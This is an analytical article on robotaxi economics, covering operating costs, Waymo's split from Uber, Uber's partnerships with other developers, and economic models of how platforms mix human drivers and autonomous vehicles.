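If each remote assistant handles only one car, the company still pays one worker per car, in an office instead of behind the wheel. Once each assistant handles 30 cars, remote assistance costs less than insurance, and adding more cars per assistant hardly changes the price of a ride.

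Waymo's cars in California stopped for this kind of help about 4 times in every 100 rides. At 16 rides a day each, 30 cars would stop about 19 times a day. If each stop took five minutes to resolve, the cars would need roughly an hour and a half of help a day, so one person could in principle look after far more than 30. The true workload is higher, because some requests probably don't involve a stop and cars also need help when a passenger is ill or leaves a door open.

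Requests can also arrive all at once. Khosrowshahi named large power failures, which knock out traffic lights, among the situations that autonomous cars have handled poorly. If hundreds of cars need advice within the same 15 minutes, a team sized for an average day will fall behind, and the cars may block the streets while they wait. An operator therefore has to handle peaks in its control room as well as on the road, and staffing for a rare emergency is expensive.

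### Cheaper cars and uncertain estimates

Waymo's newer vehicles should bring the fixed costs down. Their sixth-generation driving system uses fewer sensors than the one on the Jaguars. Waymo has put it in the Ojai, a van that now carries the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and is adding it to Hyundai's Ioniq 5. The Economist reports that American lidars, which measure distance with laser light, once sold for $100,000 and now cost little more than $1,000.

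The cost of a complete vehicle is less clear. *Waymo*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates $80,000 or more for a fully equipped car but doesn't separate the old models from the new. Khosrowshahi expects the Lucid car that Uber is developing with Nuro to cost $70,000 to $80,000. As a buyer, he has a large order to defend, and he didn't say whether the price includes all the self-driving equipment.

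If a car costs $80,000 instead of $165,000 (the middle of the range for the Jaguars) and lasts five years, the owner saves $17,000 a year, or 52 cents per paid mile at 150 miles a day. That is a large saving, but smaller than the 91 cents from doubling the mileage in the original example.

Estimates of the total cost vary even more than those for the car. Wegsheider, the BCG consultant, put the cost of operating a robotaxi at $7 to $9 a mile in late 2025. McKinsey, another consultancy, expected the cost to take a decade to fall below $2 a mile. McKinsey's Philipp Kampshoff told The Economist that robotaxi companies hadn't made cutting costs a priority because they had to make the service safe first.

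For the formula to give $8 a mile when a car drives 150 miles a day, 40% of them empty, F would have to be about $246,000 a year, which is more than the price of the whole car. BCG may have included engineers, preparations for new cities or other costs shared across a fleet of only 2,500 cars, in which case the figure should drop quickly as the fleet grows. The Economist doesn't say what the estimate covers, so we can't use it to work out how much one more ride costs.

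### Breaking even and losing money

Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo. It includes it in a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The loss a year earlier was $1.43 billion. Alphabet (2026) reported revenue of $793 million and a loss of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, so the loss for the first nine months was about $5.9 billion.

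Part of this comes from businesses other than robotaxis. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists the drone company Wing, the internet provider GFiber and the longevity research company Calico, among others, in the same division as Waymo. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue had reached an annual rate of $355 million in February 2026. At that rate, Waymo would have brought in only about a fifth of the division's revenue in the first quarter.

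Some of the division's costs are unrelated to carrying passengers. According to Sacra, its loss for the last quarter of 2025, before the period above, included a $2.1 billion employee compensation charge that Alphabet recorded because Waymo's valuation had risen. Shareholders bear that cost, but it doesn't help in estimating the cost of a ride.

On the example's assumptions, 4,488 cars driving 6 million miles a week would cost about $91 million a quarter to own and run. Alphabet's Other Bets division spent about $2.4 billion in the third quarter. The gap is probably partly because the example underestimates the cost of a robotaxi, and partly because the division also spent money on research, expansion and its other businesses. Alphabet's accounts don't show how much of the gap each explains.

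Chinese operators have been more willing to talk about unit economics. In late 2025, Baidu announced that Apollo Go had broken even per vehicle in Wuhan, and Pony.ai announced the same for its newest cars in Guangzhou. A claim like this normally means that a car's fares cover its own depreciation and daily operation, but not research, head-office staff or the cost of entering other cities.

The operator also decides which daily costs belong to the car. In the example, leaving out depot space and remote assistance lowers F to $45,000 and the cost per paid mile from $2.33 to $1.87. The robotaxi then goes from clearly more expensive than the human driver to very slightly cheaper. A break-even claim is therefore hard to judge without a list of the costs the company counted.

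Pony.ai made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, but each of its cars could still be covering its own costs. Spread over the 2,768 robotaxis it had at the end of the quarter, the loss comes to about $270 per car per day, so a profit of a few dollars a day on each car would barely reduce it. Pony.ai needs either many more cars or much more profitable ones. Since its partners buy most of the new vehicles, each car must also earn enough to cover the partner's costs and still leave something for the licence fee.

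Baidu's claim about Wuhan held for a shorter time, because it described a period when the cars were on the road and busy. When commercial service stopped there a few months later, Baidu immediately lost the fares but still had to pay for depots, and the cars kept losing value.

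## Does a ride-hailing platform still have a business when the cars drive themselves?

A robotaxi's owner has to pay for it even on days when it earns nothing, as Baidu did in Wuhan. Ride-hailing platforms have so far left that risk to their drivers. Uber now wants robotaxis on its app too, and investors disagree about whether the cars will make the company much more profitable or take away its business.

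In the optimistic prediction for ride-hailing platforms, the $13 of a $20 fare that goes to a human driver has to cover the cost of the robotaxi instead, but the platform can ask for a share of whatever is left because it found the passenger. In the pessimistic prediction, the AV developer finds the passenger through its own app, which is much easier to build than the driving system and cars it already has, so it can keep the whole $20.

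New ride-hailing apps are usually hard to start, which has protected Uber. Drivers won't log on to an app without passengers, and passengers soon delete an app without drivers. A robotaxi company only has to attract passengers. It can put 200 cars in a city and leave them there until passengers turn up, as long as its investors are willing to cover the costs in the meantime.

Uber would be safer with several similar developers that it could play off against one another.

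### Uber's own attempt to build a driverless car

In 2014 Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, told the Code Conference that Uber was expensive because passengers paid for "the other dude in the car". Without the driver, he argued, using Uber everywhere would cost less than owning a car. By 2016 he was more worried. He told Business Insider that self-driving was "basically existential" for Uber, because another company that developed it first could offer a much cheaper service and leave Uber with nothing.

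Uber had already started work on its own system. In 2015 it opened a research centre in Pittsburgh and hired dozens of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The following year it bought Otto, a start-up working on self-driving trucks. Uber tested its vehicles in Pittsburgh, California and Arizona, according to Begeek's *Uber veut devenir l'infrastructure de la mobilité du futur* (2026).

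The programme went badly. Waymo sued Uber, accusing one of Otto's founders of taking trade secrets when he left Google, and Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. A month later, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when the safety driver wasn't watching the road.

Uber's 2019 share prospectus, which had to disclose risks to investors, repeated Kalanick's worry. It warned that competitors might bring autonomous vehicles to market first and use them to compete more effectively, and it mentioned that Waymo already had a commercial service. Trying to keep up, Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving and other experimental technology, according to the prospectus.

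In December 2020, in what is usually called a sale, Uber handed the programme and $400 million to Aurora, another AV developer, in return for shares that gave it about a quarter of the company. Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick in 2017, was trying to end Uber's losses in a year when the pandemic had kept passengers at home. From then on, Uber could offer driverless rides only in other companies' cars, and Waymo had the best ones.

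### A dozen cars in Phoenix, then two whole cities

Waymo had been selling rides in Phoenix through its own app since 2020. In 2023 it agreed to put some of its cars there on Uber's app as well, in a multi-year partnership for rides and deliveries (Waymo, 2023). The partnership covered "a set number" of vehicles, which was just over a dozen, according to Quartz (2026). Phoenix remained the only city where Waymo worked through both apps, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026).

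The next two cities, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta that June, had a different arrangement. Passengers could get a Waymo only through Uber, and Uber couldn't offer any other developer's robotaxis there. A rider might get a human driver or a Waymo. If it was a Waymo, the app notified them and let them switch to a human driver, according to Fortune (2025).

Khosrowshahi said in May 2025 that the Waymos in Austin were completing more trips a day than 99% of Uber's drivers there. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many drivers work only part-time and a robotaxi can be on the road for most of the day, but the cars were clearly busy.

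After Atlanta, Waymo announced no more cities with Uber. By July 2026 it had opened in six more cities through its own app, and Uber's shares tended to fall with each announcement, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The companies' Phoenix arrangement ended in May 2026. Neither announced it, and it became known in June after riders noticed the cars had disappeared from Uber's app. Uber said the contract had run out. Waymo moved the cars into its own Phoenix fleet, which also delivers for DoorDash, Uber's main American competitor in food delivery.

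In July, Waymo gave notice that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. An Uber spokesperson said the app would run "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", and that Uber would then be free to bring in other developers. The current contract keeps Waymo's existing cars on Uber until at least May 2028, so for a few months passengers should be able to order one through either app. Uber's shares fell more than 4% to their lowest price in over a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026).

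By then Uber considered the economics of the partnership unsustainable. It was also unhappy to have learned from the media, not from Waymo, that the cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin. Waymo complained about how Uber routed and cleaned the cars, while Uber felt restricted in how it could deploy them, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. The two companies have also lobbied for conflicting rules.

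An incident in Atlanta in May 2026 shows how awkward it could be to divide the work between a ride-hailing platform and a self-driving company. Dozens of empty Waymos circled a cul-de-sac, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing. Waymo's software drove the cars, but Uber had a say in where they went between rides. A company that did both jobs would be solely responsible for such a problem, but could fix it without having to coordinate with a partner.

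### How far Waymo supports the pessimists

Phoenix is weak evidence for either prediction, because a dozen cars were too few to matter much to Uber or Waymo. Austin and Atlanta matter more, with about one in nine of Waymo's cars on the earlier estimates. Nearly all of Waymo's other cars that carry the public get their passengers through its own app, including in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Uber was well established long before Waymo arrived. A developer can evidently build a large robotaxi service without a ride-hailing platform.

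It's harder to say whether a developer is better off using Uber. Robotaxis on Uber seem to make more trips a day than Waymo's average car. On the earlier budget, those extra trips lower the cost of a ride by more than $4. If the whole difference is due to Uber's customers, a developer could pay Uber $4 a ride and still do better than with its own app.

But Waymo knows its real figures for both kinds of city, and it has still decided to open its own app. The gap may be much smaller than it looks, or Waymo may be willing to run emptier cars for a few years to gain its own customers. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has given the second reason. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports her as saying that Waymo used partners in its early days because it lacked scale, and that having a relationship with the rider is important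 to it.

Mawakana also called ordering a Waymo through Uber "a little bit of a crapshoot", because passengers couldn't be sure of getting one. Uber would call this a hybrid network, in which a human driver comes if no robotaxi is close enough. That helps passengers who just want to get to the airport, but not those who specifically want a Waymo. Waymo has been getting more passengers of the second kind, particularly visitors from San Francisco who already use its app at home.

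Khosrowshahi replies that Uber is doing well even where Waymo competes with it. On Uber's second-quarter earnings call, he reported that trip growth in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had accelerated from the first quarter, and that Uber's "category position", a term he didn't define, was higher there than a year earlier.

Some of that growth has other explanations. Uber had just used savings on insurance to cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and both areas hosted World Cup matches in June. Phoenix had neither advantage, which makes it the best of the three examples, but Khosrowshahi gave no numbers for it. The growth does suggest that robotaxis have so far attracted new customers as well as taking some of Uber's, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when Waymo has five times as many cars.

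Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, made what seems a stronger point, that the 20 largest American cities provide only 30% of Uber's gross bookings in the country and 25% of its profits. If Uber lost half its business in all 20, and its profits there fell in proportion, it would lose about an eighth of its American profits. That would hurt Uber, but it wouldn't put it out of business. The loss could be larger, because with fewer passengers each driver waits longer between rides and some drivers leave, so the remaining passengers wait longer too.

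Uber also has a delivery business to fall back on. Delivery bookings grew by 22% in the third quarter and are now within $1 billion of ride bookings, according to *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), an analysis for the investment research company Morningstar.

### Many suppliers and $10 billion

Uber is responding to Waymo mainly by forming partnerships with other companies. It has more than 30 partners, according to Begeek, and *Uber aún está en el negocio de vehículos autónomos al estilo Tesla* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the alliances extend to self-driving trucks, pavement delivery robots and drones. In a typical deal, each company supplies one part of the service. WebWire's *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Scale Robotaxis Globally*, a press release from June 2026, describes a plan in which the car maker Stellantis provides the vehicles, Wayve the driving system and Uber the customers.

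London will be an early test. In August, Uber and Wayve received licences for a one-year trial with up to 15 electric Ford Mustangs, and more than 100,000 people had signed up to be among the first riders, according to The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"*. The cars have a safety driver, so the trial saves no wages yet. Waymo also plans to open in London, where Uber will compete with it using cars from Wayve and Baidu.

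Having many developers of driverless cars doesn't guarantee a role for ride-hailing platforms. Khosrowshahi may be right that several developers will succeed, as several AI companies have, but the leading AI companies mostly reach the public through their own apps.

He also compares Uber with Google, which was late to AI search but did well because so many people already used its search engine. Google had its own AI models, though, whereas Uber gave up its self-driving system in 2020 and now depends on other companies for self-driving technology.

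To help these companies, Uber expects to commit over $10 billion in the coming years. Krishnamurthy said some of the money buys shares in AV developers, usually in stages as they meet agreed milestones, and puts Uber at the "front of the line" when their cars are ready. For example, Uber is putting $500 million into Nuro, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026). Krishnamurthy said that for every dollar Uber has invested, its partners have raised another $2.50 from other investors.

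The shares also give Uber some insurance, because it will own part of some developers if they keep most of the profit from driverless rides. But the investments it has announced are in Waymo's competitors, so they won't pay out if Waymo wins. The shares can also make Uber's results less predictable. secwatch.observer reports a pre-tax loss of $476 million in the third quarter from changes in the value of Uber's shareholdings, nearly as much as Uber's net income of $512 million, though the site doesn't say which holdings lost value.

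The rest of the money goes towards things a robotaxi service needs, such as depots, chargers and cars. Uber is putting more than $100 million into charging stations alone, according to *They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues* (Yildirim, 2026). Khosrowshahi argues that a good driving system is only one part of a robotaxi business, and that Uber can handle dispatch, charging, insurance and dealings with regulators for developers that would prefer not to.

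Small developers probably find this attractive, but it may not make them stay, since other companies also look after robotaxis. Moove, a fleet company, charges and services Waymo's cars in Phoenix, according to Sacra's *Waymo robotaxi franchise expansion*.

### Owning the cars

Krishnamurthy told investors that Uber had "about 120,000 vehicle commitments" to deliver over the next few years. He didn't explain how binding they are or who will own the cars. The largest deal The Next Web mentions is with Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, which may build up to 50,000 robotaxis for Uber. The deal is worth more than $1 billion, but $1 billion is only $20,000 for each of 50,000 cars, so someone will have to provide much more money.

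A fleet of 120,000 vehicles would cost $9 billion at $75,000 each, the middle of the range Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid car. That would leave only $1 billion of the $10 billion for shares in developers and for depots, so Uber can't be planning to buy the whole fleet with this money. Krishnamurthy said the company was working with outside investors on ways to finance the cars.

Owning even part of such a fleet would greatly change a company with only about $3 billion of long-lived assets. At the earlier estimate of $60,000 a year per robotaxi, owning and looking after 120,000 of them would cost $7.2 billion a year before they drove a mile. Uber's adjusted operating profit was $2.3 billion in the third quarter, or a little over $9 billion a year at that rate. If the cars were as busy as Khosrowshahi hopes, fares would cover the cost. In a recession, a company that owned them all could lose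 most of its profit, whereas today drivers would bear most of the loss.

Szumski would much prefer Uber to offer robotaxis that other companies own. He worries that Waymo's decision to enter new cities alone makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance cars and keep them on its balance sheet. He adds that drivers are scarce in some countries, partly because fuel is expensive. If the shortage continues, Uber may have to introduce robotaxis before they are cheap enough, instead of adding them gradually where they make sense.

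If outside investors buy the cars, Uber can keep them off its balance sheet, but it may still carry some of the risk. A fund that buys 1,000 robotaxis will want to know who pays if they stand idle. If Uber guarantees a minimum income for each car, it will bear much of the loss in a bad year.

Uber still has a good reason to own cars, because ownership would make it harder for developers to leave. Szumski prefers that Uber own none, which keeps its costs flexible, but Waymo is now leaving that kind of arrangement. Waymo could take its vehicles back in Phoenix because it owned them. If Uber owned the cars and the developer only licensed the software, a developer that left would have to start again with a new fleet.

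### 700 robotaxis and a target of 120,000

The table compares Uber's current 300 million trips a week with the trips that the robotaxis it expects on its app would make, assuming each car makes 25 a day.

| Robotaxis on Uber | Trips per week | Share of Uber's present trips |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (end of 2026) | About 120,000 | 0.04% |
| 2,000 (2027) | 350,000 | 0.12% |
| 120,000 (commitments) | 21 million | 7% |

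Even if Uber met the 2027 target, it would still have fewer robotaxi trips than Waymo makes now. Most of this year's 700 cars are probably Waymo's, so the partners that are supposed to make Uber independent of Waymo have barely started.

Several of Uber's planned robotaxis won't be ready soon. Khosrowshahi expects Rivian's to reach San Francisco and Miami in 2028. Cars with Nvidia's driving system should reach Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and 28 cities worldwide by 2028. Lucid has a new chief executive who is cutting costs, and an analyst on the earnings call asked whether the company could deliver what it had promised. Khosrowshahi was confident it could, partly because Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is a major investor in both Lucid and Uber.

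Even with 120,000 robotaxis, as in the last row of the table, Uber would still need human drivers for more than nine in ten of its present trips. That gives it time to correct mistakes, but also means that for years most of its profit will come from the human drivers it has now. Khosrowshahi said in November 2025 that "AV is not profitable today", and he expected this to last a few years, according to the newsletter Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*.

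### Lyft, Didi and Grab

Lyft, Uber's smaller American competitor, has followed much the same path. It sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021 for $550 million and now relies on partners, including Waymo. Lyft agreed to look after Waymo's cars in Nashville and, later, to offer them on its app. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, has called the relationship a "situationship" and acknowledged that Waymo has the upper hand because it controls the vehicles, the software and, increasingly, the contact with riders. Lyft has less money than Uber to buy shares in alternatives to Waymo, and no food delivery business of comparable size to fall back on.

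Didi, the largest platform in China, kept its self-driving unit but made it a separate company in 2019. It later formed a joint venture with the car maker GAC to build robotaxis. If the technology works well enough, Didi will have the car, the driving system and the customers, as Waymo does. But it also has to pay for years of research with no certainty of catching up with Baidu or Pony.ai. Uber made roughly the same bet and abandoned it in 2020.

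Grab, the leading platform in South-East Asia, has invested in WeRide and worked with it on an autonomous shuttle service in Punggol, a residential district of Singapore. Grab has less reason to hurry than Uber because drivers earn little in most of the countries where it operates. A robotaxi that cost as much there as in California would save far less in wages. Singapore, where labour is expensive, is an exception.

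### What a developer gives up by going direct

Uber can still offer a new developer passengers, who are expensive to attract any other way. It had 215 million monthly users worldwide in the third quarter, so a company with 50 cars and no reputation can have passengers on its first day. According to Platform Aeronaut's summary of a 2025 investor conference, Uber's finance chief argued that robotaxis succeed only if they stay full, and that Uber has more demand than anyone else.

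A driverless-car developer that offers rides through Uber also doesn't have to buy extra cars for busy times like Friday night, because Uber's human drivers can meet the extra demand. If the developer uses only its own app and keeps customers waiting, they may well switch to Uber.

Robotaxis are even less of a threat to Uber outside the big cities for now. Long empty drives make those places expensive for robotaxis, so human drivers are likely to keep most of the work. Uber's bookings and deliveries are also growing faster in less dense areas. In its least dense American markets, fewer than 10% of eligible people used Uber in the past year, compared with over half in the densest.

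A developer that gives this up and goes direct gets the whole fare and decides what to charge, where to send the cars and how often to clean them. It also learns who its passengers are and can keep them as customers when it expands to another city. These advantages grow with the size of the fleet, while Uber's help matters most at the beginning. Nuro or Wayve may be glad of Uber's customers today and still want their own app once they have 5,000 cars. Mawakana's account of Waymo's early days suggests that this happened at Waymo.

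Developers can also offer rides through both apps. In early 2028, Waymo could serve its own customers first in Austin and Atlanta and offer Uber its spare cars. Many would be free on a quiet Tuesday morning, when Uber has plenty of drivers, but very few on a Friday night, when Uber needs them.

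## Who keeps the money that no longer goes to drivers?

Under the earlier budget, a robotaxi that drives 300 miles a day can carry a passenger 8 miles for about $11.30. A human driver and the platform's insurance cost $15 for the same trip, which leaves about $3.70 to share. That is less than half of the driver's $7.80 wage, because much of the money saved on wages goes to sensors, depots and remote staff. If the robotaxi drives only 150 miles a day, the trip costs about $3.60 more than it would with a human driver.

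The $3.70 could go to riders as a lower fare, or the platform could leave the fare at $20 and keep the difference. The AV developer could take almost all of it by charging the platform for the use of its driving system, and whatever the developer kept would belong to its investors. A city could take a share by taxing robotaxi rides.

How much of the saving reaches riders depends largely on competition. If one company controls all the rides and demand falls in a straight line as the fare rises, the textbook result is that the company passes on half of the $3.70 saving, cutting the fare by $1.85. A bigger cut would attract more riders, but it would also reduce what the company earns from people who would have ridden anyway. If several companies have equally cheap cars, they can undercut one another until the fare has dropped by nearly the whole $3.70.

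The same applies between a platform and its suppliers. If only one developer has a good driving system, it can ask for most of the saving. If five developers have one, the platform can choose the cheapest.

A city could tax robotaxi rides by up to $3.70 each before they lost their cost advantage, or by more if it also taxed human-driven rides. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) lists taxation among the policy questions that become more urgent with the prospect of cheaper trips in autonomous vehicles.

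At Waymo's valuation of $126 billion, a 10% return for its investors would be $12.6 billion a year. If Waymo kept the whole $3.70, plus the $1.50 that Uber earns on a $20 ride, it would need about 47 million rides a week to earn that much, more than 90 times what it provides now.

### Keeping drivers when AVs are cheaper

Researchers began to model platforms with both drivers and AVs well before Uber offered robotaxis. *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a single platform that sets fares, pays drivers for each ride and can run AVs at a fixed cost. Drivers join only if they expect to earn as much as they could elsewhere. They may go home after any ride, whereas AVs stay in service and the platform pays for them all the time.

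Using a small network with a city centre and two suburbs, the researchers found that the platform may not switch to AVs as soon as they cost less than drivers. Each place has the same number of potential riders. Everyone in the suburbs is going to the centre, and everyone in the centre is going to one of the suburbs, so about twice as many people want to travel in as out.

In dollars, suppose that a driver gets $10 a ride and continues after 70% of rides, and that no rider would pay more than about $33. The model's equations then give the following result for every 100 potential riders in each place:

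1. With drivers only, the platform makes the most money by charging about $23 from the suburbs and $19 from the centre. At those fares, 60 people travel in and 42 travel out.
2. Of the 60 drivers who arrive in the centre, 18 go home and 42 continue, which is exactly enough to take the 42 passengers out. The platform doesn't need the other 18 there and doesn't have to pay them.
3. An AV that comes in also has to go back out. If it costs $9.50 a trip, the platform pays $19 for the round trip.
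4. Everyone willing to pay the current fares already has a ride, so the platform has to lower both fares slightly to fill the AV. After those discounts, one more passenger in each direction adds only about $18.60 to revenue.

The AV would lose about 40 cents on each round trip, even though it costs 50 cents less per trip than a driver, so the platform is better off without it. The paper's thresholds, converted to the same dollars, are as follows.

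| Cost of an AV per trip | What the platform runs |
|---|---|
| More than $9.29 | Drivers only |
| $8.55 to $9.29 | Drivers and AVs |
| Less than $8.55 | AVs only |

Drivers keep some of the work here because they can leave when and where the platform doesn't need them. This advantage is fairly small and depends on how often they leave. If they keep working after 90% of rides, the range in which the platform uses both drivers and driverless cars shrinks to about 3 cents.

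The model also shows that a platform without competitors might pass on little of the saving to passengers. If an AV costs $6.67 a trip, a third less than a driver, the platform uses only AVs and its profit rises by about a fifth. The fare from the centre drops from about $19.30 to $16.70, but the fare from the suburbs hardly changes.

A fuller version, in *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan, 2019), compares three ways of assigning passengers: to drivers first, to AVs first, or in proportion to the number of each. All three give the platform the same maximum profit, because every vehicle gets a passenger at the fares that maximise profit. A platform could therefore put drivers first without losing profit, but this result assumes steady demand. In practice, demand varies and some vehicles have to wait for passengers.

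In these models, the platform always sets drivers' pay at what they could earn elsewhere. Drivers who lose their work therefore lose no income, so the models are a poor guide to what a driver with few alternatives would lose.

### Two platforms in a price war

Uber has to compete for riders, so it can't just set the most profitable fare. In *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Siddiq and Taylor (2022) model two competing platforms that choose their fares, wages and the size of their driverless fleets, and find that cheaper rides can leave both worse off.

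Suppose two platforms each earn $1.50 on a $20 ride. Both move half of their rides to AVs, saving $3.70 on each of those rides, so their average cost per ride falls by $1.85. If competition for passengers then lowers the fare by $2, each platform earns $1.35 per ride. Neither can easily go back, because both have already paid for the cars and whichever raised its fare would lose passengers.

Who gains depends on what AVs cost and who owns them. In this model, the cars can belong to the platforms or to private individuals, who choose when to make them available.

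| Effect of giving platforms access to AVs | AVs are expensive | AVs are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' profit, if platforms own the AVs | Falls | Rises |
| Platforms' profit, if individuals own them | Rises | Falls |
| Riders and drivers, taken together | Worse off | Better off |
| Society as a whole, if platforms own the AVs | Worse off | Better off |
| Society as a whole, if individuals own them | Better off | Better off |

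The second row is the most surprising. When individuals own cheap AVs, two rival platforms can each add many of them at short notice to compete for passengers, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits*, an account of the study in UCLA Anderson Review, which Siddiq's university publishes. The price war is more limited when the cars are expensive.

The third row combines riders, who generally gain, with drivers, who lose. If AVs are cheap, many enter service and fares fall enough for riders' gains to exceed drivers' losses. If AVs are expensive, drivers still earn less, but riders save too little to offset this. A policy that benefits the two groups overall may still badly hurt drivers unless someone compensates them.

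Siddiq told UCLA Anderson Review that partnerships between platforms and AV developers resemble platforms owning the cars, because the partners decide how many cars to provide before they know the demand. That puts Uber in the first row. A robotaxi costs $2.33 per paid mile, against $1.88 for a driver and insurance, so it seems closer to the expensive column, where platforms make less profit and drivers lose more than riders gain.

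In an early draft, Siddiq and Taylor examine what happens if only one of two platforms gets AVs. The other platform may benefit, because drivers become cheaper to hire when its rival needs fewer of them. But the platform with AVs also has a reason to cut fares, which would hurt the other. Which effect is stronger depends on how drivers respond to pay and riders to fares. Lyft could therefore gain from Uber's robotaxis in a city where drivers are scarce and riders don't compare prices much.

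Competition should still matter once drivers are gone. *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates robotaxi companies that learn by trial and error what to charge and where to send their empty cars. It uses taxi records for one evening hour in three American cities to compare a single operator with two sharing the same number of cars.

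| City | Change in combined profit with two operators |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 15.2% lower |
| Washington | 7.1% lower |
| Southern Manhattan | 0.7% higher |

In every city, fares were lower with two operators than with one, by up to 27% in San Francisco. But passengers generally waited longer, since the nearest free car might belong to the other company. The operators lost the most where demand was uneven, because each had fewer cars to cover it. With a second robotaxi company, riders would probably get a good part of the saved wages through lower fares, though longer empty drives would use up some of the savings.

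### One app or two

Riders may pay more than before even if robotaxis are cheaper to run. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a city where demand is uncertain, the number of AVs is fixed and human drivers join and leave. A larger network is more efficient because its cars are closer to passengers. The paper compares markets with one AV supplier and with several, and markets where drivers and AVs share one dispatch platform or use separate ones.

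Fares end up higher than with drivers alone if there is only one AV supplier, it uses a separate platform, and drivers respond strongly to changes in their earnings. This is probably because the AVs take many of the drivers' passengers, and drivers who can easily find other work then leave. Those who remain are further from each passenger, so their rides get slower and more expensive. The AV company then doesn't have to charge much less than the drivers' platform, and it can keep most of what it saves on wages.

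San Francisco comes fairly close to this. Waymo is the dominant supplier there and has its own app, and many of Uber's drivers work part-time. But the model describes a settled market. Waymo is still adding cars, so it has more reason to attract passengers now than it may have later.

Only a shared platform guarantees lower fares in all the cases that Lian and van Ryzin consider, which gives Uber a strong academic argument for a hybrid network. Fares are also lower with several AV suppliers than with one, whichever platform they use. However, a fare cut of 10 cents would satisfy the guarantee, so riders wouldn't necessarily get most of the money. A shared platform with no competitors could keep a lot of it.

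*Evolution of Ride Services*, a study on the website of the University of Maryland's business school, looks at competition between a ride-hailing firm and a robotaxi company that owns its cars. In many cases in larger markets, the ride-hailing firm has more customers, higher fares and higher profits, even if its costs are higher. Riders pay more because they get a car sooner, so a robotaxi company may have to charge less to make up for its longer waits.

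### Hiring drivers while buying their replacements

A hybrid network needs drivers to keep working while the platform adds the cars that will replace them. *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (Castro and Frazelle, 2024) models a platform that chooses both the drivers' wage and the size of its own AV fleet. According to *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026), the platform in that model assigns passengers to its AVs first, and drivers get the rest.

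Drivers in this position consider their chances of getting a passenger as well as the pay rate. Suppose they receive $20 for each hour with a passenger and are busy 60% of the time, so they earn $12 an hour. The platform raises the rate to $24 to attract more drivers. But this makes human rides more expensive, which gives the platform a reason to buy more AVs. If drivers are then busy only 45% of the time, they earn $10.80 an hour and some quit, so the platform ends up with fewer drivers despite the higher rate.

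In Castro and Frazelle's model, a platform can end up worse off if it is able to buy more AVs after seeing how many drivers turn up. Drivers know that more AVs may come, so they demand a higher wage, and the higher wage makes the platform want more AVs. In some cases this costs the platform over 38% of its profit, according to a library summary of the paper. Uber might therefore benefit from promising drivers a limit on the number of robotaxis in their city, if it could convince them that it would keep the promise.

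Drivers don't lose in every model. *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models drivers who decide for themselves where to wait. Too many may go to the airport, for example, because each hopes for a good fare. A platform that can send AVs wherever it likes can influence where drivers choose to go, so that fewer of them waste their time. In some settings, this raises drivers' effective pay and leads the platform to hire more of them.

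In other settings, AVs displace drivers and reduce what they earn. The outcome depends on the cost of AVs and on whether drivers or AVs get passengers first. Dispatch rules, which no driver can see, are therefore as important to drivers' pay as the advertised rate.

Riders can lose as well, particularly far from the centre. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of New York by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, which used 1.1 million midday trips from January 2020. With 13,000 human drivers and no AVs, 93% of the people who requested a ride got one. As AVs joined the fleet, the platform favoured them, and drivers left faster than AVs arrived. When service became too poor, the platform favoured human drivers again until it had enough AVs to do without drivers.

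In the end, 9,000 AVs served 84% of requests. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square but by 13% in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island. Average waits rose by about a minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some outlying areas. The researchers assumed that nobody waits longer than 20 minutes, so people in those areas were close to giving up on a ride. The saved wages in this simulation go mostly to the platform, partly as a result of worse service for riders on Staten Island.

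### Robotaxis that wait for the drivers' sake

Castro and Frazelle's platform sends passengers to AVs first, which seems sensible because an AV already on the road costs little extra to use. But a platform that still needs human drivers on Friday night has to give them enough work the rest of the week, and this can leave expensive AVs idle, as Freund and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*.

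Suppose a platform has 10 AVs, 10 drivers and 15 passengers. The cheapest choice is to fill all the AVs and leave five passengers for the drivers. But if half the drivers are idle for long enough, they will quit and won't be there when 20 people want a ride. So the platform gives some of the AVs' passengers to drivers. This may be best for the platform, but the AV supplier has paid for cars that sit empty. The supplier expects this and so provides fewer AVs.

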